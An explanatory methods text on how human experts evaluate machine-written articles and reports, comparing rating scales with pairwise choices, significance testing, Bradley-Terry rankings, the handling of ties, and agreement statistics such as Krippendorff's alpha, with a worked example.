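An anchor can describe what the rater would do with an article instead of how good it is. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) did this with professional fact-checkers, on 12 claims about climate change. For each claim, the fact-checkers read a published article by a human expert and three machine-written ones, without knowing which was which. One machine-written article came from the researchers' own system, QRAFT, one from a version of STORM that they had adapted to the task, and one from a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini. The fact-checkers scored them on five five-point scales:

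| Writer | Relevance | Comprehensibility | Importance | Evidence presentation | Publishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4.41 | 3.91 | 2.83 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| STORM, adapted | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.47 | 4.16 | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human expert | 5.00 | 4.66 | 3.25 | 4.79 | 4.83 |

On the publishability scale, a 1 means the article is of no use. A 2 means it offers ideas about structure but the fact-checker would rather start from scratch, and a 3 means it could save time as a first draft. A 4 means it needs some edits, and a 5 means it is ready to publish. The scale is ordinal, and averaging the scores still assumes the steps are equal, but a reader knows what separates a 2 from a 3.

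The adapted STORM scored above the midpoint on the other four criteria and only 2.00 on publishability. Nobody could have guessed from those four scores that the fact-checkers would rather write the article themselves. They complained that STORM's articles were repetitive and full of extraneous detail. (It was designed to write encyclopedia articles, so this is no verdict on its original purpose.)

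The importance scale rated whether an article explains why the claim is worth checking. The human experts' articles scored 3.25 on it, lower than those from QRAFT and STORM, yet the fact-checkers considered the experts' articles almost ready to publish. They said some organisations would accept an article without this explanation. The criterion came from an interview in which one fact-checker said some organisations require it, so the low score partly reflects differences in house rules.

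Several of these anchors for 3 begin with "Unsure", so a fact-checker who can't decide and one who is certain the article is mediocre would both choose 3. A publishability scale would still have suited the STORM study well, especially the editors who already approve drafts for Wikipedia.

### Five points or seven

Shao and colleagues gave the editors a seven-point scale because they wanted a finer-grained evaluation. They added descriptions at 2 and 6, but the ten mean scores all fell between 3.25 and 4.15. From 3 to 5, the editors had the same three descriptions that the LLM judge had from 2 to 4, so the longer scale helped only with articles that an editor thought quite bad or very good.

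Little evidence shows which scale length is better for this purpose. Amidei and colleagues found that five points was the most common choice, but that doesn't show it works better. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), which used 40 crowdworkers for each task, continuous scales gave more consistent ratings of chatbot replies than Likert scales did. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that when language models were the raters, their agreement with human labels varied with the design of the scale. Three-point scales did worst for judgements of sentiment, though their correlations were still 0.87 to 0.90. Neither study had experienced editors score the same long articles on both five and seven points.

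Raw agreement is not comparable across scales of different lengths, because raters are more likely to agree by chance on a shorter scale. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, the two raters' scores were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time on a five-point scale. Two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time on the same scale and 39% of the time on a seven-point scale.

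## When is it better to ask editors to choose between two articles?

Ruth's and Daniel's scores are hard to combine because the two editors use the scale differently. If researchers only want to know which of two systems writes better, they can instead have each editor choose the better article. Choosing is usually quicker than scoring, and raters tend to agree more about choices than about scores, although most of the evidence comes from material much shorter than an encyclopedia article. Researchers can't tell from these choices whether an article is fit to publish, and the choices become unreliable when two articles are about equally good.

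### Setting up the comparison

Both articles have to cover the same subject. Otherwise, an editor who loves lighthouses may choose the lighthouse article over a better one about tax law. Researchers hide which system wrote which article. They also randomise the order for each editor and subject, so that a habit of favouring the first article can't help either system. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), researchers took both precautions when raters scored pairs of texts. They asked for preferences in a separate study, so that raters wouldn't feel pressure to choose the text they had just scored higher.

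*Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) describes a familiar effect in marking, where an average text gets a higher score after a run of weak texts than after a run of strong ones. Raters seem to compare each text with the ones before it, even when they are giving scores. In a pairwise study, the researchers at least decide which texts are compared.

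Researchers must also decide whether an editor may call the two articles equal. Editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 judgements and oRAG's in the other 14, so either they had to choose or none of them wanted a tie. Other studies offer degrees of preference. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, raters could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or declare a tie. The researchers counted a tie as half a win, and found that the models ranked the same whether they used all five options or combined strong and weak preferences.

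### What a choice leaves out

Editors can choose between two articles without agreeing on what a 5 means, so it no longer matters that Daniel keeps all his scores between 3 and 5. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adds that a second person can usually check a choice by reading the two texts, whereas it is hard to show that a particular grade is correct.

An editor's choice between two articles doesn't show how much better one is than the other. Suppose system A writes slightly better than system B on each of 40 subjects, and one editor per subject notices. A wins 40 to 0. If A instead writes much better on 26 subjects and slightly worse on the other 14, it wins only 26 to 14, though it is much better on average. The count measures how consistently editors prefer a system, and researchers can easily mistake that for how much better it is. Options such as "much better" recover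 some of the missing information, but editors then need to agree on what "much" means.

Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) point out in *To Rate or Not To Rate* that even a wide margin in preferences may only mean that a poor system beat a very poor one. If Shao and colleagues had collected only preferences, nobody would know that the editors rated both systems near the middle of the scale.

### How strong is 26 to 14?

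Shao and colleagues report the preference count without a significance test. The usual one is the sign test. If the editors had no preference between the systems, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 26 or more of the 40 choices going to STORM would be 0.040. Including the equally unlikely outcome of 14 or fewer gives a two-sided p-value of 0.081. With one more choice for STORM, the p-value would have been 0.038, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

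This calculation assumes that the 40 choices are independent, which they are not. Two editors read each pair, and if STORM's article on Typhoon Hinnamnor really was the better one, both were likely to choose it. One remedy is to count subjects instead of choices. A subject goes to a system only if both editors chose its article, and subjects that divided the editors drop out. STORM's lead of 12 choices then becomes a lead of exactly six subjects, but the p-value depends on how often the editors agreed:

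| Subjects on which both editors agreed | STORM to oRAG | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 14 of 20 | 10 to 4 | 0.18 |
| 20 of 20 | 13 to 7 | 0.26 |

More agreement between two editors makes the evidence weaker. If they always agree, they give only one opinion per subject, and a 13 to 7 split would not be unusual in 20 coin tosses.

Each editor also judged several pairs. An editor who prefers long articles could have chosen the longer one every time, so counting those choices as independent evidence gives them too much weight. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured this problem for scores by simulating studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three scores per summary. When the same three raters did all the scoring, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, when the correct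 rate was 5%. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. The STORM study had ten, so although its preference count leans towards STORM, the evidence is probably weaker than 0.081 suggests.

### From choices to a ranking

With two systems, a count of choices is all anyone needs. With three or more, researchers usually fit a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each system gets a positive number, its strength, and the probability that an editor chooses A's article over B's is

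P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. Many researchers use the logarithms of the strengths instead, so that the probability depends on the difference between two numbers. Wettig and colleagues write it that way.

Suppose we add a third system, C, and editors make 30 choices for each pair. They choose A over B 20 times and B over C 20 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit these results exactly, because 4 / (4 + 2) and 2 / (2 + 1) are both two thirds. With these strengths, the model predicts that editors will choose A over C with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, which is 24 times in 30. If they do, the same strengths fit all three results exactly.

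Real results seldom fit a set of strengths exactly. Suppose the editors choose A over C only 18 times. No set of strengths now matches all three results, so the researchers use the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, which are about 2.1, 1.4 and 1.

| Pair | Editors' choices | Choices the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 17.7 to 12.3 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 17.7 to 12.3 |
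| A against C | 18 to 12 | 20.3 to 9.7 |

The best-fitting strengths always reproduce each system's total number of wins, which here is 38 for A, 30 for B and 22 for C. They don't reproduce the results of the individual contests, so they can hide circular preferences. If editors chose A over B, B over C and C over A, 20 times to 10 in each case, every system would have 30 wins and the model would give all three the same strength. Editors could easily produce such a circle by focusing on organisation in one comparison and on sources in another. A strength of 4 also has no meaning by itself, because multiplying all the strengths by ten changes no prediction.

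The model is useful partly because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Three systems make three pairs and six make fifteen, and Wolfert and Kucherenko consider full pairwise comparison unwieldy from about four systems upwards. The model can estimate a result for A against C without a direct comparison, as long as editors have compared both with B. Showing an editor several texts at once also reduces the work. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank three research reports, with ties allowed, and split each ranking into three pairs. These pairs give less information than three separate judgements, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

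Schools use the same model to rank pupils' work. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of paired comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. Pupils in one class write on the same task, so a rater can sensibly compare any two of their texts. Comparing a generated article on a typhoon with one on a film festival makes less sense, so a study like STORM's can rank the systems but can't rank all the articles against each other.

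### Scores and choices on the same material

Several studies have collected both kinds of judgement on the same items, which is the fairest way to compare them. The measures of agreement differ, so only figures within a row are comparable:

| Material | Measure of agreement | Scores | Choices or rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of gesturing characters | Reliability of an average over 12 raters | 0.62 | 0.77 |
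| Chinese paintings | Kendall's W | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| News summaries, coherence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| News summaries, repetition | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pupils' descriptions of a school | Reliability of the panel's average | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The videos come from Wolfert and Kucherenko, whose 100 participants watched a computer-generated figure gesture as it spoke. The participants scored how human-like the movements were from 1 to 5, and also compared pairs of videos, picking the more human-like one or marking them equal. Choosing took 25 seconds a page and scoring took 31. Both methods found the same large difference between systems. The reliability figures in the table are for the average of 12 people's judgments, and individuals agreed with each other far less. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14 between individuals for scores and 0.23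 for choices.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 experts for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, five for each of three types of painting. Kendall's W measures how closely the experts' rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The experts made about twelve times as many choices as scores, which would favour choices, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they evened out the numbers. They also found that choices alone were not enough. Two methods of converting choices into scores gave nearly identical results when they used paintings with well-agreed ratings as fixed points, but diverged substantially without them.

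Neither study concerns articles, and a rater can take in a painting or a short video at once. Results for text are more mixed. Steen and Markert had crowdworkers either score news summaries from 1 to 7 or rank five summaries of the same story without ties. Ranking nearly doubled alpha for coherence but lowered it for repetition. Most of the summaries had little repetition and had received a 7, so the workers who ranked them had to invent an order. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judging students' short answers reached an alpha of 0.66 when they sorted answers into categories and 0.80 when they compared them.

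Scoring also did better on the pupils' texts. Bouwer and colleagues gave two raters five example texts of increasing quality, with fixed scores from 70 to 130, and asked them to place each of 183 texts against these. Six other raters with similar training compared the same texts in pairs. The two raters with examples were more consistent than the six who compared pairs, though each rater in both groups worked for roughly four hours. A good set of examples seems to give raters much of the benefit of comparing texts in pairs. But the scores bunched around the middle of the scale, while the pairwise choices separated the weak texts from the very weak ones.

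England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found that comparing exam scripts in pairs was as reliable as ordinary marking and much quicker than having two examiners mark each script, according to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*.

### A matched test on expert documents

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to editors judging articles. In this study, 51 practising lawyers judged documents that a language model had written for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers told the model to write versions that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other qualities, which gave them an intended order to test the lawyers' judgements against. Each lawyer used a scoring checklist on some tasks and chose between pairs of documents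 on others.

The lawyers chose the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used the checklist, they gave that version the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a checklist took 4.7.

This is the best evidence that choices suit long expert writing, but much of the advantage may come from length. The versions meant to be better were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones, asked returning lawyers to choose again, and estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the advantage over chance. If that share holds for all the comparisons, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%, and other qualities for the remaining six. Choices would then be barely ahead of the checklists,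 which may also have rewarded length. A longer legal analysis can be better because it covers more cases, so some of the preference for length may have been sound judgement.

The lawyers' speed is another reason for caution, because Yang and colleagues suggest it may have come partly from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. Editors who chose between two Marram Point articles in two minutes would have no time to open a footnote. The checklists also differed from STORM's scales, since they awarded or deducted points for many small items specific to each task. Two versions got the same points on an item about three quarters of the time, so the checklists may have been too coarse to register the difference. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, cites a test on US exams in which pairwise judging with a rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

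The lawyers also often disagreed when they had to choose. A lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, though the lawyers had generally read different versions of the documents.

### What to do about ties

People often can't reproduce their own choice when two texts are close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare the same chatbot answers in two sessions. People who first called one answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". These rates are uncertain because there were only 75 repeated comparisons, but the difference is what one would expect if many slight preferences are close to guesses.

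Allowing ties spares editors the guess, but it creates a new way to disagree. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, had pairs of doctors compare answers to 400 health questions on six criteria, including correctness and helpfulness. The doctors could choose either answer, call them equally good (a tie) or call them equally bad. They disagreed in 1,239 of the 2,400 judgements:

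| One doctor's verdict and the other's | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A winner, and a tie | 819 | 66% |
| A winner, and "equally bad" | 172 | 14% |
| Opposite winners | 138 | 11% |
| A tie, and "equally bad" | 110 | 9% |

The doctors named opposite winners in fewer than 6% of all judgements. They mostly disagreed over whether one answer was better or the two were tied, and on some criteria this left agreement no better than chance. A tie option therefore brings back a little of the problem with scales, because raters need a shared idea of "about equal". Removing the option would not have settled all of these disagreements. If every doctor who declared a tie had picked a winner at random instead, about 410 of those 819 disagreements would have become opposite choices. The answers in this study were at most three sentences long, despite the "long-form" label, so the proportions may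 be quite different for whole articles.

Researchers then have to decide how to count ties. Suppose editors prefer A 20 times and B 8 times, and declare 12 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 26 out of 40, or 65%. Dropping the ties gives A 20 out of 28, or 71%. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao and colleagues used to check their painting scores, treats a tie as an outcome with its own probability. With any method, researchers should publish the number of ties. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a score of 65% came from 20 wins, 8 losses and 12 ties or from 26 wins and 14 losses.

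## Does an overall preference follow from the scores on single criteria?

In the STORM study, adding up an editor's scores on five criteria didn't always predict which of two articles the editor preferred. Shao and colleagues examined 14 cases in which an editor preferred oRAG's article to STORM's. In three of them the choice went against the editor's own scores, and in at least six of the other 11 the editor had given STORM's article a lower verifiability score.

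The totals support the idea that verifiability influenced the choice. Across the 40 judgements, the verifiability scores add up to 154 for oRAG and 152 for STORM. If STORM's article scored at least one point lower in six judgements, it must have scored at least four points higher in total over the other 34, and editors chose STORM in 26 of those 34.

Shao and colleagues did not publish the same check for the 26 choices in STORM's favour, so we can't tell how many of all 40 choices went against the scores. If the rate were three in 14, as it was for the choices in oRAG's favour, the total would be eight or nine. The true number is probably lower, because STORM had higher scores on average and a careless choice against the scores was more likely to favour oRAG.

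An editor's overall preference can differ from the total of their scores without any mistake. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on every score for the two Marram Point articles. A's article leads by one point for organisation, B's leads by two points for verifiability, and the other criteria are level. Ruth counts every criterion equally and prefers B's article. Daniel gives organisation three times the weight of verifiability, so A's lead counts as three points against B's two, and he prefers A's article. His preference is consistent with his scores, even though their unweighted total favours B. An editor may also object to something that no scale covers, such as promotional tone. However, one or two editors may have mixed up the articles, since they gave their scores and preferences on separate forms.

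### Five experts and six systems

Hwang and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI studied this question using research reports. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, through the freelancing site Upwork. The reports were on computer science questions and came from six systems: two of the institute's own, OpenAI's deep research tool, Elicit, Perplexity and STORM. The researchers put all the reports in the same format.

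The experts ranked the reports in groups of three by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, and were told to follow their own preferences. The rankings for 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The institute's systems came first and second in the final ranking, STORM came fourth and Perplexity came last.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit would bring it to only 77.5% even if all the other pairs were such cases. The 82.9% figure fits full credit, which would mean that one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner in about 28% of pairs, and that they chose opposite winners in about 17%. If so, most of the disagreement was over whether a difference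 was large enough to matter, as with the doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' study.

### Agreement and the gap between systems

Hwang and colleagues also calculated agreement for subsets of the six systems:

| Systems | Pairs on which two experts agreed |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best, a middling one and the worst | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

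Experts agree more easily that a good report beats a poor one than on which of two good reports is better. Coefficients such as alpha also fall when all the articles are about equally good. The size of the effect is uncertain. If the systems appeared equally often, any two were compared on only about 40 of the 200 questions, which gives the first and last figures a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Hwang and colleagues also used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were best and worst. The worst system is the one experts tended to rank last, so some of their agreement about it follows from how it was identified.

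The Wikipedia editors had a task more like the one in the first row, because STORM and oRAG differed mainly in their research.

### What each expert cared about

For a further 45 questions, the experts judged the reports on each criterion before ranking them. They marked irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how fully each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for a few central claims. The same person gave both kinds of judgement on the same reports.

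How closely overall rankings followed each criterion differed from expert to expert. Hwang and colleagues, who give the experts pseudonyms, report that FancyFox's rankings most closely followed that expert's own judgements of relevance and coverage. WoolyCat's rankings followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. The experts also rated informativeness, background, organisation and flow, which mattered to them in varying degrees. Hwang and colleagues conclude that each expert has a personal standard for a good report, and therefore that much of the variation is not random error.

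This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In this part of the study, only one expert judged each of the 45 questions, so FancyFox and WoolyCat never read the same reports, and some of the difference between them may come from the reports. No expert judged more than ten questions, or 30 pairs.

An LLM judge provides a second comparison. It scored the reports on similar criteria, and Hwang and colleagues counted how often it favoured the same report as the expert's ranking, and how often it favoured the same report as the expert's own judgement on that criterion. Over all 135 pairs from the 45 questions, the results were:

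| Criterion | Judge matched the expert's ranking | Judge matched the expert's own judgement of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 27% | 50% |
| Coverage | 25% | 59% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 51% | 50% |
| Share of claims that their citations support | 47% | 58% |

The judge agreed fairly well with the experts on coverage, but its coverage scores did not predict which report an expert liked best. A study that tested a coverage score only against overall preferences would wrongly conclude that the score was worthless. Some of the gap may come from ties, because Hwang and colleagues adjusted how often the judge declared a tie to suit each kind of human data. On the two citation criteria, the judge agreed with the experts' rankings nearly as well as with their direct judgements, which suggests that the experts considered citations when they awarded medals.

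The average of the judge's four scores matched the ranking on 61% of pairs, more than any single score did. An overall preference seems to combine several criteria, with no single one determining it.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

The experts chose 20 of the 45 questions from an existing test set, picking ones close to their own fields. They wrote the other 25 on subjects they knew intimately, such as their current research. Hwang and colleagues call the first condition near-expert and the second deep-expert.

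The judge's average score matched the experts' rankings on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%) in the near-expert condition and 43 of 75 (57.3%) in the deep-expert condition. Hwang and colleagues infer that language models can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet match someone who knows the subject deeply. The difference could easily be due to chance. The conditions also differed in other ways, since the mathematician took part only in the deep-expert condition, where the research tool Falcon replaced Elicit.

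In a more informative follow-up, the researchers showed the experts 151 passages from 20 reports on which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own verdict about 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Near-experts switched more often, while experts reading answers to their own questions more often called the difference subjective. Perhaps people who know a subject well can see why another reader would want a passage that they would cut. The reported p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 151 passages were independent, though they came from only 20 reports.

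The study can't show whether deep experts agree with each other more than near-experts do, since each of these questions had a single expert.

Hwang and colleagues advise researchers to use overall preferences to compare systems, not to assess single reports or criteria, and to ask about each criterion directly. They recommend recruiting deep experts to judge detailed content and near-experts to simulate a general reader. They also advise researchers to publish the disagreements and describe which systems the experts compared. The table above gives good support for the advice against inferring criteria from preferences. The advice to trust preferences at the system level is more tentative, because it rests on a comparison with an LLM judge over six systems. Hwang and colleagues could have tested it more directly by checking whether two halves of the panel ranked the systems in the same order.

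*CompareDR* (2026) follows the advice about criteria but keeps each judgment a simple choice. For each pair of reports, a reviewer picks A, B or a tie for overall quality, then does the same for each of five criteria.

### Why the agreement figures are not comparable

Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement, which looks poor beside the figures they list from four other studies of long answers or reports: *OpenScholar* (2024), *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), *ResearchQA* (2025) and *DeepResearchGym* (2025).

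| Study | Raters | Material | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 hired experts | Reports from six systems | A tie against a choice is a disagreement | 55.0% |
| *OpenScholar* | 16 researchers | A model's answer and a person's | Raters could declare a tie | 68% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Over 70 people with master's degrees | Reports from four systems | Preferences came from overall scores | 68.4% |
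| *ResearchQA* | 31 doctoral-level researchers | Answers from two systems | Raters could declare a tie, but the comparison used only winners | 84% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | 7 of the paper's own authors | Reports from seven systems | No ties | Kappa of 0.87 |

Differences in how ties are treated could alone explain much of the spread. Hwang and colleagues' figure is 82.9% under their lenient rule for ties, about the same as the 84% in *ResearchQA*.

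The highest kappa, 0.87, corresponds to agreement on about 93% of pairs if chance agreement is 50%, as it is when raters must choose and pick each side equally often. But it comes from the conditions that made agreement easiest. The seven raters had worked on the same paper and presumably had similar ideas about what a good report was. The systems also differed enormously, because two of the seven systems were not designed to write long reports. An LLM judge gave the best system 89.5 out of 100 for clarity and the worst 9.5.

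Before experts saw any answers, *ResearchQA* used a language model to predict how much valid answers to each question would vary, and removed the questions with high predicted variation. This is a sensible way to build a test that a computer can mark, but it also removes questions on which experts would probably disagree.

*DeepResearch Bench* inferred preferences from scores, without having anyone choose between reports. Three experts scored four reports on each subject, and of any two reports, the one with the higher overall score counted as preferred. These preferences are therefore affected by differences in how raters use the scale.

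Two more recent studies show that which panel appears to agree more can depend on the statistic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and the kappa was 0.428. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel of 105 researchers compared research ideas. Two judges agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60. The first study has the higher percentage but the lower coefficient. Neither comparison settles which panel agreed more, because kappa and alpha are calculated differently and the second study counted a tie as half a vote for each side.

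Readers need the individual votes to sort out such problems, but those votes can be lost. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reports 69.8% agreement among its human raters but states that only aggregate results remain, so nobody can now check how the researchers treated ties or calculated the figure.

### When coverage outweighs the other criteria

The researchers behind *OpenScholar*, a system that answers scientific questions from published papers, also collected scores and preferences on the same answers. The experts compared each model's answer with one that a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher had written. They scored both from 1 to 5 on three criteria and then chose the better one. The table gives each model's average lead or deficit against the human answers, and the results of the choices:

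| Model | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| *OpenScholar*, small model | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| *OpenScholar* with GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The experts preferred the human writers to GPT-4o by a wide margin, but preferred the small model to the human writers, although it was worse than them on two of the three criteria. If the criteria counted equally, the first two models would both be about level with the human writers, since their leads and deficits add up to 0.1 and 0.0. Coverage seems to have counted for more than organisation. GPT-4o may also have been marked down for its citations, which none of the three criteria covered, because it invented most of its references when it could not search.

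The experts' written reasons are consistent with this. In a sample of 59 explanations, experts named coverage as a key factor in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%.

Coverage is hard to separate from length. The answers from the two versions of *OpenScholar* were 2.0 and 2.4 times as long as the human ones. Length alone does not explain the result, because when the researchers shortened 50 answers from the stronger system to an average of 333 words, the experts still preferred them to the human answers or called a tie for 75% of the questions. But an expert who spends an average of five minutes on two answers has little time to check more than their coverage.

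### The reasons experts gave in writing

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history to give a written reason for every choice. Of the 35 people who took a paid trial, 13 qualified and wanted to continue. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field.

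The questions came from two Reddit forums where people ask for explanations. Experts compared a popular human answer with either a less popular one or one from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and noted whether the decision was hard. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and were paid $3.25 for it. The study collected 260 judgements of 140 pairs. The answers averaged only about 100 words, so the experts could consider each one far more closely than an editor can consider an article.

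Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. The other three fields had one expert each, so agreement could not be measured there. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 pairs. History may have been easier to agree about because the model did badly there, with experts choosing the human answer about three times in four. But agreement was lowest in economics, where preferences were even more one-sided, with experts choosing the model's answer 90% of the time.

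Xu and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 50 of the experts' explanations and in 50 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study of a different system. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and six times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often gave weight to conciseness and specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

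The two groups read different answers, and the experts' explanations were more than three times as long, so they had room to mention more. The experts' form also asked them to comment on factual errors, unanswered parts of the question and ease of reading where relevant, while crowdworkers could skip the explanation. The difference between the groups is probably real, but the counts exaggerate it.

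The explanations also show how two competent people can make opposite choices. Two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One answer used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. The first physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The second chose it because the analogy made the idea easier to understand. Both had noticed something true about the answer, and separate scores for accuracy and clarity would have recorded their views better than a single choice.

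Two biologists chose the same answer about how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, so a count of preferences shows full agreement. But their reasons differed. One thought the two answers contained the same information and the chosen one had a clearer example, while the other thought the rejected answer lacked detail.

Length was again a good predictor of which answer experts preferred. They chose the longer one in 68% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

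Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score for such answers is not meaningful, and that researchers should evaluate qualities such as completeness and accuracy separately. The examples support separate evaluation better than they support the claim that an overall score is meaningless, because experts who agree 80% of the time have a good deal in common, even when they would give different reasons.

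## How is Krippendorff's alpha calculated?

Krippendorff's alpha compares the gap between two editors' scores for the same article with the gap between any two scores in the study. An alpha of 0 means that the two gaps are equally large on average. The coefficient comes from content analysis, a research method in which trained readers classify newspaper articles and similar material. Its inventor, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the formula as

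alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For scores that researchers treat as interval data, the disagreement between two scores is their difference squared, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

### A worked example

Suppose Ruth and Daniel score five articles from 1 to 7 for organisation.

| Article | Ruth | Daniel | Gap | Gap squared |
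|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 10, and Do is their average over the five articles, which is 2.

De is calculated from every possible pair of scores, regardless of who gave them or which article they were for. The ten scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, which form 45 pairs.

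| Gap | Number of pairs | Pairs × gap squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 45 | 136 |

De is 136 divided by 45, or 3.02. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/3.02, or 0.34.

An alpha of 0.34 means the editors' squared disagreement was 34% lower than it would be for randomly paired scores. It doesn't mean they agreed on 34% of the articles. They gave the same score to only one of the five.

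"Chance" here means shuffling the scores the editors gave. Alpha ignores points on the scale that nobody used, so De is small if everyone stays between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale.

### Other ways to measure disagreement

Researchers can replace the squared difference with another measure of distance. For nominal data, which are categories with no order, the distance is 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones. Ratings of 2 and 6 then count as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 5 and 6.

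For ordinal data, the distance between two scores depends on how many of the scores lie between them. Each of the ten scores gets a place in order from lowest to highest, and tied scores share their average place. The 2 is in place 1, the 3s share place 2.5, the 4s share 4.5, the 5s share 7.5 and the 6 is in place 10. The distance between two scores is the squared difference between their places. A 4 and a 5 are 9 apart, while a 2 and a 3 are only 2.25 apart, because six of the ten scores are 4s or 5s and only three are 2s or 3s.

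Applied to the scores above, the three distances give very different results:

| Distance | Do | De | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Ordinal | 13.3 | 17.0 | 0.22 |
| Interval | 2.00 | 3.02 | 0.34 |

The nominal version counts a near miss as heavily as a large disagreement, and the ratings differ on four of the five articles. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) reports the same pattern in a larger example. Five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha was 0.48 with the nominal distance and 0.76 with either the ordinal or the interval distance, because most disagreements were by only one step.

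As Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) explain in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally*, "Krippendorff's alpha" can mean either the general formula or one of the specific distances that Krippendorff recommends for use in it. A paper that reports alpha therefore needs to name the distance it used.

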